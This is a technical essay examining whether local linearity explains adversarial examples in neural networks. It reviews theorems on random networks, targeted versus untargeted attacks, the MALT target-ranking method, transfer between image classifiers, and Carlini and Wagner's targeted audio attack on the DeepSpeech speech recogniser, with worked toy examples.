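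A rough calculation for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights shows that a linear prediction can remain fairly accurate across many linear regions. The network has 10,000 input values and a million hidden units, and the input has length 100. A step of length 1 at right angles to the input turns it by about 0.01 radians, so a random unit switches on or off with probability 0.01/π, or about 0.3 per cent. About 3,200 units switch along the way, so the path leaves its starting region and crosses about 3,200 region boundaries. But the gradient is a sum over the roughly half a million units that are on, and the switches change it by only about 8 per cent of its length. The linear prediction for a step along the gradient therefore stays within about 8 per cent.

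### What the theorems on random networks prove

The theorems start from a fact about random linear functions. If w points in a random direction, it is nearly perpendicular to any given input x, and w·x typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the length of the gradient, ‖w‖, gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d. For the colour image, that is about 1/388 of its length.

A random network shares this weakness if its gradient changes little enough near the input x. Bubeck and colleagues show that if an attacker takes a gradient step meant to change the output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest fractional change in the gradient within the step's length of x. If the output is 1 and the attacker aims for a change of −2, the sign flips as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length at x within that distance, so a single step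 can succeed with far less linearity than the theorems establish.

For smooth activation functions, the gradient is steady because the second derivatives are of order 1/√d (ignoring logarithms), so over a distance R the gradient changes by about R/√d. ReLU has no useful second derivative, so the proof instead relies on counting the units that switch on or off, much as in the rough calculation above.

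Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem in this series in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Bubeck and colleagues replaced its many small steps with one, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to deeper networks. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) is the latest extension and covers convolutional networks.

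| Theorem | Random networks covered | Attack | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Many small steps | The gradient stays long |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth, width less than exponential in d | One step | The gradient is nearly constant in a neighbourhood |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no layer exponentially wider than another | One step | The gradient is nearly constant in a neighbourhood |
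| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, fixed depth, any growing width, very general activations | One step | The output is nearly linear along the gradient |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations, fixed depth, limited growth in width | One step | The gradient is nearly constant in a neighbourhood |

Daniely and Schacham prove only that the gradient never becomes small near the input. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore makes steady progress until the output's sign flips, even if the gradient changes direction. The attack succeeds even though this result implies none of the four claims in the first table. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the line the attack follows. That is enough for their theorem, but it does not establish near-linearity along paths in other directions.

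*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) also gives a proof, one that doesn't rely on linearity. The proof considers all the rotated copies of an input. Rotating an input doesn't change the distribution of a random network's output, so the output is typically positive on a good share of the copies and negative on another good share. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size, so almost every input has a neighbour for which the output has the opposite sign. The proof covers random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and doesn't require the layers' widths to stay in proportion, but it doesn't give a method for finding the neighbour.

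I take this to narrow what linearity explains, at least for random networks. They would have adversarial examples nearby even if they were far from linear, and near-linearity explains why one gradient is enough to find them. Montanari and Wu draw a similar line when they discuss depth. A very deep random network becomes rougher, they note, and will still have adversarial examples if its output takes both signs often enough, but a single step will probably have more trouble finding them. (Some very deep random networks escape altogether, because, as Bartlett and colleagues proved, their output is almost constant.)

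### Why trained networks and chosen targets remain open

Taken literally, the conditions of these theorems exclude most real networks, trained or not. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. This requirement is surely a by-product of the proof. When Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for every sampled input once d and the width exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers did the same at larger sizes. However, these experiments recorded sign flips, which can occur even when the linear approximation predicts the output poorly.

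Training is the bigger obstacle. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) partly overcame it in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. In "lazy" training, a very wide network fits its data while each unit's weights hardly move from their random starting values. They proved that one gradient step still fools every two-layer ReLU network in this regime, including those that classify new data well. For an input of d values, the theorem requires the network's width to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the input has about 3 million values. Their experiments with smaller trained networks agreed with the theorem, but resistance to attack increased as the weights moved further from their starting values. The theorem is therefore a weaker guide to networks that change more during training.

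In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) also found that lazy training can make a network less robust, because badly scaled random initial weights remain after training. Some of the vulnerability in these results may come from those weights rather than from what the network learned.

Melamed and colleagues prove a theorem about trained networks that does not require lazy training. They assume that all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, and that gradient descent trains only the first layer of a two-layer network with a smooth activation. Under these assumptions, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data subspace is nearly constant at the intermediate scale. This is because gradient descent changes each unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the perpendicular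 part of the weights keeps its random initial value and the network is effectively untrained in those directions. The theorem does not cover directions within the subspace, and Melamed and colleagues accept that the success of multi-step attacks shows standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale.

These theorems all concern a network with one output and an attack that flips its sign, so they don't cover attacks that aim for a chosen target among many classes. For random networks, I expect the argument to carry over. The gap between two logits is itself the output of a random network, so one step could push the target's logit above the true class's. The target's logit would also have to exceed every other class's, but the highest of 1,000 independent logits of typical size 1 is only about 3.2. A step several times longer should therefore be enough, and it would still be tiny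 compared with an input of length 388. In a trained network, however, the logits are not independent, and a step that raises the target's logit may also raise those of other classes.

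## Why forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing any error

With 1,000 classes, a targeted attack has to raise the target's logit above the other 999, while an untargeted attack only has to raise one wrong class's logit above the true class's. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls the targeted version "a strictly harder problem". Part of the difficulty exists even when the logits are exactly linear.

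### The shape of a target region

In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the boundary between any two classes is flat and divides the input space into two half-spaces. An input is misclassified if it lies in at least one of the 999 half-spaces where a wrong class beats the true class, but it gets the target's label only if it lies in all 999 half-spaces where the target beats another class. A straight line that enters a half-space never leaves it, so once a step causes an error, longer steps in the same direction do too. But the same line can enter the target's region and then leave it, or miss it entirely.

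Suppose the input is a single number x, which starts at 0. The true class's logit is always 3, the target's is 2 + x, and a third class's is 0.5 + 2x.

| x | True class | Target | Third class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | True class |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | Target |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | Third class |

The target wins only for x between 1 and 1.5. Even though the linear prediction of every logit is exact at any distance, an attacker who steps too far causes an error other than the intended one. If the third class had a logit of 1.5 + 2x instead, the target would not win anywhere, because the third class would pass the target at x = 0.5, before the target overtakes the true class at x = 1.

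### How far away each class is

With many input values, the attacker also has to choose a direction. Let the logit of class j be wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and let the true class lead class j by a gap of z_true − zⱼ. A change d closes the gap by (wⱼ − w_true)·d. For a given Euclidean length, this is largest when d points along wⱼ − w_true, and it then equals the length of d times ‖wⱼ − w_true‖₂. The shortest change that closes the whole gap therefore has length

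distance to the boundary with class j = (z_true − zⱼ) / ‖wⱼ − w_true‖₂

The numerator is how far class j is behind, and the denominator is how fast it can catch up. Suppose one class is 2 behind and the norm of the weight difference is 1, while another is 4 behind with a norm of 4. The distances are 2 and 1, so the class with the lower logit is nearer. (If the budget limits the maximum norm instead, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute entries of wⱼ − w_true.)

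For the nearest wrong class, this formula gives the exact distance to an adversarial example, because no other class can outscore the true one within that distance. For any other target it gives only a lower bound, because a third class may outscore both by the time the target's score matches the true class's.

### How a single step can miss a reachable target

For example, a gradient attack might start from an input with two values, x₁ and x₂, both 0. The logits are 3 for the true class, 1 + x₁ for the target class, and 3x₁ + x₂ for a third class.

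The formula gives a distance of 2 to the boundary between the true class and the target. But at (2, 0) the third class has a logit of 6, well above the other two. To reduce that logit, the attacker must also lower x₂, and the nearest corner of the target's region is at (2, −3), a distance of 3.6.

The targeted form of FGSM misses this region at every ε. At the starting point, softmax gives the third class a probability of only 4 per cent, so that class barely affects the gradient of the target's loss. The step is (ε, −ε), which makes the logits 3, 1 + ε and 2ε. The third class's logit exceeds the target's once ε is above 1, but the target's logit doesn't reach the true class's until ε = 2.

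An iterative attack with a budget of ε = 4 and small enough steps does reach the target. As the third class gains probability, the gradient changes and stops the attack from raising x₁ too far. The attack ends near (2.1, −4), where the logits are 3, 3.1 and 2.3.

The logits here are exactly linear, but a targeted attack still needs many steps because the loss is curved. Needing many steps is therefore not in itself evidence against linear logits. An attacker who computed the gradient of every logit at the start, instead of the gradient of one loss, could solve for the right change directly.

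### One-step targeted attacks on images

In the appendix to their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs and took a single gradient step to raise the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class in a convolutional maxout network. The step worked every time for frogs and trucks, but 24.7 per cent of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. The average over the ten classes was 75.3 per cent.

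The result for trucks is striking because the network labelled none of the noise images as trucks without the step. The result favours the linear account, but noise is far from anything the network was trained on. An attacker can also keep drawing new noise until the step works, which isn't possible when the task is to alter a particular photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that the method might do worse with more classes, since a step that raises one class's score may also raise another's.

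Carlini and Wagner later measured how often attacks on real images produced the chosen class. They counted a one-step attack on an image as successful if any ε they searched produced the target. They estimated the easiest and hardest ImageNet classes from 100 random targets. The table gives their success rates.

| Data | Attack | Easiest class | Average class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
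| MNIST | One step | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| MNIST | Many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | One step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Many steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |

A step along one gradient is enough to cause some error on practically every image, but on ImageNet it almost never produces a chosen wrong answer. The step length can't explain this, because the search covered every length.

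The targets were also close to the original images. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack hit the target on every ImageNet image, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.32 for the easiest class, 0.96 for an average class and 2.22 for the least likely one. Even the largest of these amounts to changing each pixel value by about 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the maximum norm, the iterative attack needed a change of 0.006 for an average target, while a single-step attack needed 0.064 in the 2 per cent of cases where it worked.

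Results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest that steps that miss their target class often still cause errors. They took one step towards the least likely class on Inception v3, the ImageNet architecture that Carlini and Wagner also attacked, and the network misclassified about 70 per cent of the images. Such steps never produced the least likely class in Carlini and Wagner's test, so the network almost certainly assigned the misclassified images to other classes.

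Untargeted errors also concentrate in the classes that are easiest to reach. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that untargeted FGSM caused 52.4 per cent of handwritten 1s from MNIST to be classified as 8s, 12.3 per cent as 2s and 9.2 per cent as 3s. On ImageNet, the easy mistakes can be uninteresting, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the least likely class, so that a dog would be mistaken for something like an airplane.

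One-step targeted attacks on ImageNet succeed only 2 per cent of the time, although they should almost always work if the logits are linear and the classes have independent random weights. Either the rivals' gradients overlap heavily with the target's, or the gradients change along the step because the logits are non-linear, or both. I suspect both, given how little the one-step error rate on ImageNet depends on ε, but success rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

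### Targeted examples on other networks

An attacker who makes a targeted adversarial example on one network and runs it on another has to force the chosen answer on both. Liu and colleagues gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a target class far in meaning from its true one. Their untargeted examples usually fooled other networks, but targeted examples made on a single network "almost never transfer with their target labels".

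A change fools the second network, which the attacker didn't use, if it pushes the true class below any other class, but the target carries over only if the change lifts the target class above all the others. The same image can therefore fool both networks and get a different wrong label from each. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) counts such cases as untargeted transfer only, and describes the success of targeted transfer on ImageNet as "abysmally lower".

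Errors transfer between networks more readily than chosen targets do, which counts against the idea that different networks share mistakes because they all resemble the same linear classifier. If the resemblance were close, the target should transfer along with the error. A partial resemblance fits better, with the networks' gradients overlapping enough to dislodge the true class but not enough to control which class replaces it.

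Kurakin and colleagues found that targeted iterative examples transferred badly even when any error counted as success. They tested four versions of the Inception network at ε = 16, using only examples that had fooled the network they were made on. Between 47 and 59 per cent of one-step untargeted examples fooled another version, compared with 30 to 46 per cent of iterative untargeted examples and 9 to 15 per cent of iterative examples aimed at the least likely class. The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on its own network. They suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of one network, which would make sense if the extra gradients mostly reflect that network's curvature.

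Targeted transfer has improved a lot since 2016. Liu and colleagues got a large share of target labels to transfer by attacking several networks at once, and some of the resulting images fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model they had never seen. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) attacks a single network and raises the target's logit directly. It uses 300 iterations, compared with the 20 that Kurakin and colleagues used at ε = 16.

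The success rate still depends heavily on the second network. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), examples made by a standard attack on ResNet-50 with random targets caused DenseNet-121 to give the target answer in 44.9 per cent of cases, but Inception v3 in only 3.9 per cent. Refining the finished examples in an additional stage raised these figures to 66.3 and 13.6 per cent.

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a much higher average success rate, 87 per cent for targeted and untargeted attacks alike. Averages this close are hard to reconcile with the other results unless it counts any wrong answer as a success, even for targeted attacks.

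The number of possible answers may matter too. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that transfer gets worse as the target gets more specific. A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels, while a speech recogniser could output about 10²⁶ different five-word sequences. On this hypothesis, a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 would also transfer worse if the attacker demanded a more precise output than a single label.

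### Aiming at targets in order to cause any error

Hitting a target is harder than causing any error, but aiming at a target can cause more errors than moving away from the true class. Kurakin and colleagues ran both kinds of iterative attack on the same ordinarily trained ImageNet network with ε = 16. The network still classified 25.9 per cent of the images correctly after the attack that moved away from the true class, but only 0.7 per cent after the attack that moved towards the least likely class.

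*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains how an untargeted attack can go wrong even on a linear model. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an iterative attack that moves the input back within the allowed budget whenever a step leaves it. Untargeted PGD typically raises either the loss for the true class or the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one.

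One example has a single input value and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the true class if the attacker moves the input far enough left. The other wrong class gains on the true class as the input moves right, but can't overtake it within the budget. An attack that starts at a random point in the right half follows the margin to the right and gets stuck at the edge of the budget, with the input still correctly classified. Half of all starting points fail this way, so an attack with two random starts succeeds 75 per cent of the time. In a more extreme version, two starts succeed only 25 per cent of the time.

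Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class, increasing only the gap between that class's logit and the true class's. They prove that this always finds an optimal untargeted attack on a linear model if the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is for a limit on the maximum or Euclidean norm. Each gap is a linear function, so following its gradient leads to its largest value within that set. If an allowed change can raise a wrong class's logit above the true class's, the run for that class will find such a change.

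On a million randomly generated linear classifiers with one input value and three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example 96.16 per cent of the time when one existed. Its success rate fell to 92.39 per cent when only one of the wrong classes was within reach. MultiTargeted is guaranteed to succeed in every such case.

The advantage carried over to some deep networks. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05 and 53.07 per cent, while ordinary PGD with the same computation lowered it to 44.51 and 53.70 per cent. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly more effective, lowering accuracy to 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.43 for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being less linear near its inputs, so that many random starts help more than a choice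 of targets. The differences are small, but their directions match the theorem.

### MALT: ranking targets by their linear distance

Running an attack separately for each class is practical with ten classes but takes a lot of computation with 1,000. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing robustness, therefore runs its targeted attacks only against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. A class with a high logit isn't necessarily near, as the distance formula shows.

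Melamed and colleagues designed MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) to choose the targets better. The attack has four stages:

1. Compute the logits of the original image and take the 100 wrong classes with the highest ones.
2. For each of these classes, compute the gradient of its logit at the original image. Divide the class's gap to the top logit by the norm of the difference between the two gradients. This is the distance formula, with gradients in place of weights.
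3. Sort the classes by this distance and keep the nearest nine.
4. Attack these nine in order with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, for up to 100 steps each. Stop at the first success.

Melamed and colleagues derive the ranking for Euclidean distance, although their tests limit the maximum norm.

MALT fooled each of nine networks from a public robustness benchmark on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded. Four of the networks were for CIFAR-100 (a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes) and five were for ImageNet. MALT also lowered accuracy by up to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, which is at most seven extra images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet.

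Two of the extra ImageNet successes illustrate the effect of the ranking. MALT reached a class with only the 18th-highest logit in one and the 52nd-highest in the other. AutoAttack's targeted runs never tried either class.

MALT's gain in speed is larger. On an image that resists every attack, MALT needs 1,900 forward or backward passes through the network, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack's early stages succeed on more images.

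Most of this saving comes from the attacks that MALT leaves out. AutoAttack's own targeted APGD runs take 1,800 passes, almost as many as all of MALT, and a random search that uses no gradients takes another 5,000. The ranking takes 100 passes, and with the targets it selects, nine APGD runs can match all four of AutoAttack's components. When Melamed and colleagues instead aimed the same APGD attack at the nine classes with the highest logits, it fooled the network on fewer images.

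Other checks also support MALT's ranking. MALT's first-choice target accounted for a larger share of its successes than the first choice did when targets were ranked by logit. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under attack was 59.84 per cent whether MALT ranked all the wrong classes or only the top 100, so the initial cut to 100 classes seems to have lost nothing there.

### Knowing which target is near and knowing how to reach it

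MALT ranks candidate target classes using gradients at the original image, so its success is evidence that these gradients remain informative out to the attack distance. But ranking the classes correctly requires much less linearity than predicting how large a step is needed to reach one. If every class were three times as far away as its gradient implied, the ranking would still be correct, even though a step of the predicted length would always fall short.

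The gradients can also change direction during the attack without changing the order of the targets much. MALT allows for this by computing up to 100 new gradients for each target. DeepFool, an older untargeted attack, uses the same linear distance but recalculates it after every step.

Melamed and colleagues' theorem about two-layer networks gives only limited support for the ranking. For a move of length R perpendicular to the training data, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes by at most about

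20·L·R·√(log(m/δ) / k)

where L limits how sharply the activation function bends, m is the number of hidden units, k is the number of perpendicular dimensions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. (A second term is negligible when m is large.)

With L = 1, a million hidden units, 150,000 perpendicular dimensions and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the bound is about 0.22R. For an activation whose slope never exceeds 1, the minimum gradient length the theorem guarantees is less than 1, so the bound becomes useless once R exceeds about 4.5. The ImageNet tests allowed changes of 4/255 per value, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 6.1. The gradient may change far less than the bound allows, but the theorem can't prove this for the largest changes allowed in the tests. The theorem also covers a network with only one output, so Melamed and colleagues are extrapolating when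 they conclude that the order of many classes stays stable.

Their measurements are more direct. On one ImageNet network and one CIFAR-100 network, they moved from each test image to the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps and measured how much the gradient had changed at each step, as a fraction of its original length. The change was very small in random directions. It was larger along the gradient because small deviations accumulated.

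The average change along the gradient was nearly the same for both networks, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues count this in favour of near-linearity, since the change did not grow with dimension. But the theory makes the stronger prediction that the change shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. Two networks with different architectures, training data and budgets are not enough to test this.

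They also compared the logits with their linear predictions at 100 points between an image and its adversarial example. In the cases they plotted, the actual logits followed the predictions fairly closely. This is the right comparison for a targeted attack because it shows the target and its rivals together. But they show only a few examples and give no average error. All the networks in these experiments had also been trained to resist attacks, unlike the ImageNet network on which one-step targeting failed.

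The match was worse for the photograph that MALT attacked by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. The logits curved more visibly along the path, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. The gradients at the original photograph still placed that class among the nine nearest, and APGD reached it by recomputing the gradient at each step.

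## The interpolation experiment on speech recognition

MALT chooses its targets from a fixed list of classes, each with its own logit, but a speech recogniser has no such list because it outputs a whole sentence. Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition, Houdini, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner built an attack that could produce any phrase short enough to fit the recording, then used one of its results to test the linear account.

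In one pair of recordings that Carlini and Wagner put online, the software transcribes the original as "without the dataset the article is useless" and a barely altered copy as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

### From a waveform to characters

The software is DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser that Mozilla modelled on papers from the Chinese company Baidu. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017) describes the first release, a network with over 120 million parameters that got 6.5 per cent of words wrong on a standard test of clean speech. It turns sound into text in four stages:

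1. The input is a waveform with 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit whole number.
2. A preprocessing step cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, or frames, and converts each into 26 numbers that describe how its energy is spread across frequencies. According to Mozilla's slides, *BerlinNLP*, the windows last 25 milliseconds, and the network receives 50 of them per second.
3. Three layers of ReLU units process the frames. A layer of LSTM units, which keep a running memory, then passes information along the recording in both directions, so the output for one frame can depend on all the others.
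4. A final ReLU layer and a softmax give each frame a probability for every symbol: the 26 letters, a space and a special blank.

A five-second recording therefore has 80,000 input values, 250 frames and, with 28 symbols per frame, 7,000 logits. The attacker changes the input values, so the gradient has to pass back through all four stages, including the conversion to frequencies.

### The CTC loss

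A training set for speech recognition pairs recordings with sentences, but doesn't mark when each letter occurs. DeepSpeech therefore uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which adds up the probabilities of every way of aligning the sentence with the audio frames.

Each way of doing this is an alignment, with one symbol per frame. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text. In Carlini and Wagner's example, where ε is the blank, "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would merge into one.

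For a smaller example with numbers, take a recording of two frames and an alphabet of two letters.

| Frame | a | b | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Three alignments, "a a", "a ε" and "ε a", produce the text "a". Their probabilities are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, which add up to 0.69. The CTC loss is minus the natural logarithm of this sum, or 0.37. An attacker who wanted the text "b" would start from a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 2.53.

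Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. In *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, Hannun (2017) calculates that 50 characters fit into 100 frames in almost 10⁴⁰ ways. An algorithm can compute the sum quickly by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text, and the result has a gradient like any other loss.

The loss measures how probable the target phrase is, while the transcription depends on whether some other phrase is more probable. If the software searched all phrases, it would always output a target with a probability above one half, but it could also output one with a much lower probability. In practice the software only approximates this search. Hannun points out that greedy decoding, which picks the most probable symbol in each frame and then applies the two rules, can miss a phrase whose probability is spread over several alignments. Beam search tracks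 several candidate phrases and is less likely to make this mistake.

### The attack

Carlini and Wagner look for a change δ to the waveform that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖₂² + c × (CTC loss for the target phrase)

The constant c sets the weight given to the transcription relative to the size of the change. No sample may change by more than a limit τ, which starts out large. Whenever the attack succeeds, it lowers τ and searches again, stopping when it can find no further solution. The search runs for up to 5,000 gradient steps and takes about an hour on a single graphics card. Finished audio files store whole numbers, and rounding could undo the result, so the attack adds a little random noise before checking the transcription.

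They tested the attack on the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. For each recording they picked ten wrong transcriptions at random, excluding any with more characters than the recording had frames. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, even though a single misspelling or extra space counted as failure.

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion in decibels, comparing the largest change to any sample with the loudest sample in the recording. The mean was −31 dB, which corresponds to a largest change of about 2.8 per cent of the loudest sample. They describe this as roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Some targets needed much larger changes than others.

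| Target | Distortion | Largest change, as a share of the loudest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Random phrase, second version of the attack | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Random phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |

The second version of the attack starts from a finished adversarial example and keeps its alignment. The CTC loss keeps making an "A" more A-like even when the only remaining mistake is elsewhere, so this version replaces it with a loss that stops raising a character's score once that score is the highest. But the results are reliable only against greedy decoding.

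Longer targets are harder too. Each additional character costs about 0.1 dB, which makes the change about 1 per cent larger.

### Two lines from one recording

Carlini and Wagner tested whether the first gradient alone would have been enough by comparing two straight lines that start at the same recording. The first leads to a targeted adversarial example that their attack had already found, and the second follows the targeted FGSM direction for the same distance. They measured the CTC loss for the target phrase at points along both lines.

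Close to the recording, the loss is lower on the FGSM line, but it soon levels off, while the loss on the other line keeps falling to below 10. DeepSpeech outputs the target phrase only when the loss is below 10.

A transcription with a loss of 10 can still be the most probable one, even though its probability is only about 1 in 22,000, because that probability is a product over all the frames. In a recording of 250 frames, a single alignment with an average probability of 96 per cent per frame has a loss of about 10.

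Carlini and Wagner conclude from the two curves that adversarial examples lie so far from the original recording that "solely relying on the local linearity of neural networks is insufficient" for constructing targeted ones. This is a claim about what an attacker can achieve with local information. At the end of the paper they go further and make a claim about the shape of the function, writing that "linearity does not hold on the audio domain", though they call the evidence preliminary. They attribute the non-linearity to the frequency conversion and the LSTM units, although Goodfellow and colleagues had listed LSTMs among the units that engineers design to behave linearly.

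FGSM did work as an untargeted attack on speech, although iterative attacks needed less distortion.

### What the crossing rules out

If the loss were linear, no change to the input could lower it more than an FGSM step with the same maximum norm. So if another direction lowers the loss more than FGSM at even one distance from the original input, the loss is not linear out to that distance.

A second argument works for any norm. If the loss were linear, its plot along each of the two lines would be straight. Both plots start at the same height, so the one that fell faster at first would stay lower. The FGSM curve falls faster at first but ends up higher, so at least one of the curves bends.

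These arguments hold even though the rival line was chosen with hindsight. The attack took up to 5,000 gradient steps to find an endpoint with a low loss, so the loss along that line was bound to end low. But if the loss were linear, no search could have found a line along which the loss is higher than along FGSM's line at first and lower at the end.

Some bending is inevitable, because the CTC loss can't go below zero and a falling straight line eventually would. The result is interesting because the FGSM curve flattens while the loss is still too high for the target phrase to appear.

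### Linear logits can produce the same crossing

The toy cat-and-dog classifier had a curved loss even though its logits were exactly linear. With three possible answers, the same effect can make two curves cross.

Take a single frame with a target symbol, the symbol that currently wins and a third symbol. Let u be the current winner's logit minus the target's, and let v be the third symbol's logit minus the target's. Softmax gives the target a probability of 1 / (1 + eᵘ + eᵛ), so its loss is

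L = ln(1 + eᵘ + eᵛ)

Suppose that the input has two values, a and b, which both start at 0, and that both gaps are exactly linear:

u = 6 − 2a − b

v = −6 + a + 3b

At the start, the current winner has a probability of 99.8 per cent, and the third symbol has almost none. The gradient of the loss is therefore nearly equal to the gradient of u, about (−2, −1). Increasing either input lowers the loss, so the targeted FGSM step moves along (1, 1). The rival line moves along (1, −1). After a step of t, the two changes have the same length in both the maximum and Euclidean norms.

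| t | Loss on the FGSM line | Loss on the rival line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 18.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 30.00 | 0.05 |

FGSM is well ahead at t = 1 and t = 2, but the rival is ahead by t = 3. On the FGSM line, u = 6 − 3t and v = −6 + 4t. The target never wins on this line, because it overtakes the current winner only when t exceeds 2, and the third symbol has already passed the target at t = 1.5. On the rival line, u = 6 − t and v = −6 − 2t, so the target wins once t exceeds 6.

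In this example the FGSM loss falls and then rises again, whereas in the speech experiment it levelled off. A small change to the example, setting v = 3 − a + b, makes the loss level off here too. FGSM still moves along (1, 1), but the third symbol now stays exactly 3 ahead of the target, so the FGSM loss falls from 6.05 to about 3.05 and stays there. The rival's loss equals the FGSM loss at t = 3 and reaches 0.05 at t = 9, as before.

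The crossing in Carlini and Wagner's plot therefore shows that the loss is non-linear, but not that the network is. It also doesn't fully support their narrower conclusion. Here, as in the earlier example where a single step missed a reachable target, the gradients of all the logits at the start would have revealed the successful direction, so local linearity would have been sufficient even though FGSM failed.

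DeepSpeech offers many more opportunities for another symbol to overtake the target along the FGSM line, because every frame has about 26 symbols besides the target and the current top prediction.

### Separating the two sources of curvature

Several papers on image networks work out how much of the curvature comes from the softmax. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) treats the logits of a ReLU network as exactly linear around an input and uses this to derive a formula for the curvature of the loss. *TASTE* (2026) likewise attributes all the curvature of the softmax probabilities at a typical input to the softmax, provided the logits are piecewise affine. But these formulas hold only within a single linear region.

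For smooth networks, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) splits the curvature of the loss into two terms. One depends on the gradients of the logits and the curvature that the softmax introduces, and the other on the curvature of the logits. The first term remains even if the second is zero.

Measurements in the same paper, from an image network trained on CIFAR-100, give a rough idea of how much curvature comes from the softmax and how much from the logits. Penalising the curvature of the network's layers during training reduced the average curvature of the loss from about 6,060 to 1,140, while the average length of the gradient rose slightly, from 19.7 to 22.0. If the softmax term stayed about the same, it accounted for at most about a fifth of the original curvature, and the logits accounted for the rest. This makes it less likely that the softmax explains everything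 in DeepSpeech, but the comparison is loose, because the two networks are very different and the figures measure curvature at the original inputs, not over the distance an attack moves them.

A plot of the loss is sometimes enough to show that the logits aren't linear. If the logits are linear along a line and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss along that line equals the variance of the logits' slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss curve is convex and never falls below its tangent at the starting point. If the measured loss does fall below that tangent, the logits can't be linear.

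On the rival line in the toy example, the tangent predicts a loss of 3.01 at t = 3 and 0.02 at t = 6. The true values, 3.05 and 0.69, are both higher because the loss is convex along this line and so lies above its tangent.

The CTC loss needs more care because it sums over alignments. In terms of the logits, it is

(a log-sum-exp for each frame, added up) − (a log-sum-exp over all alignments of the target)

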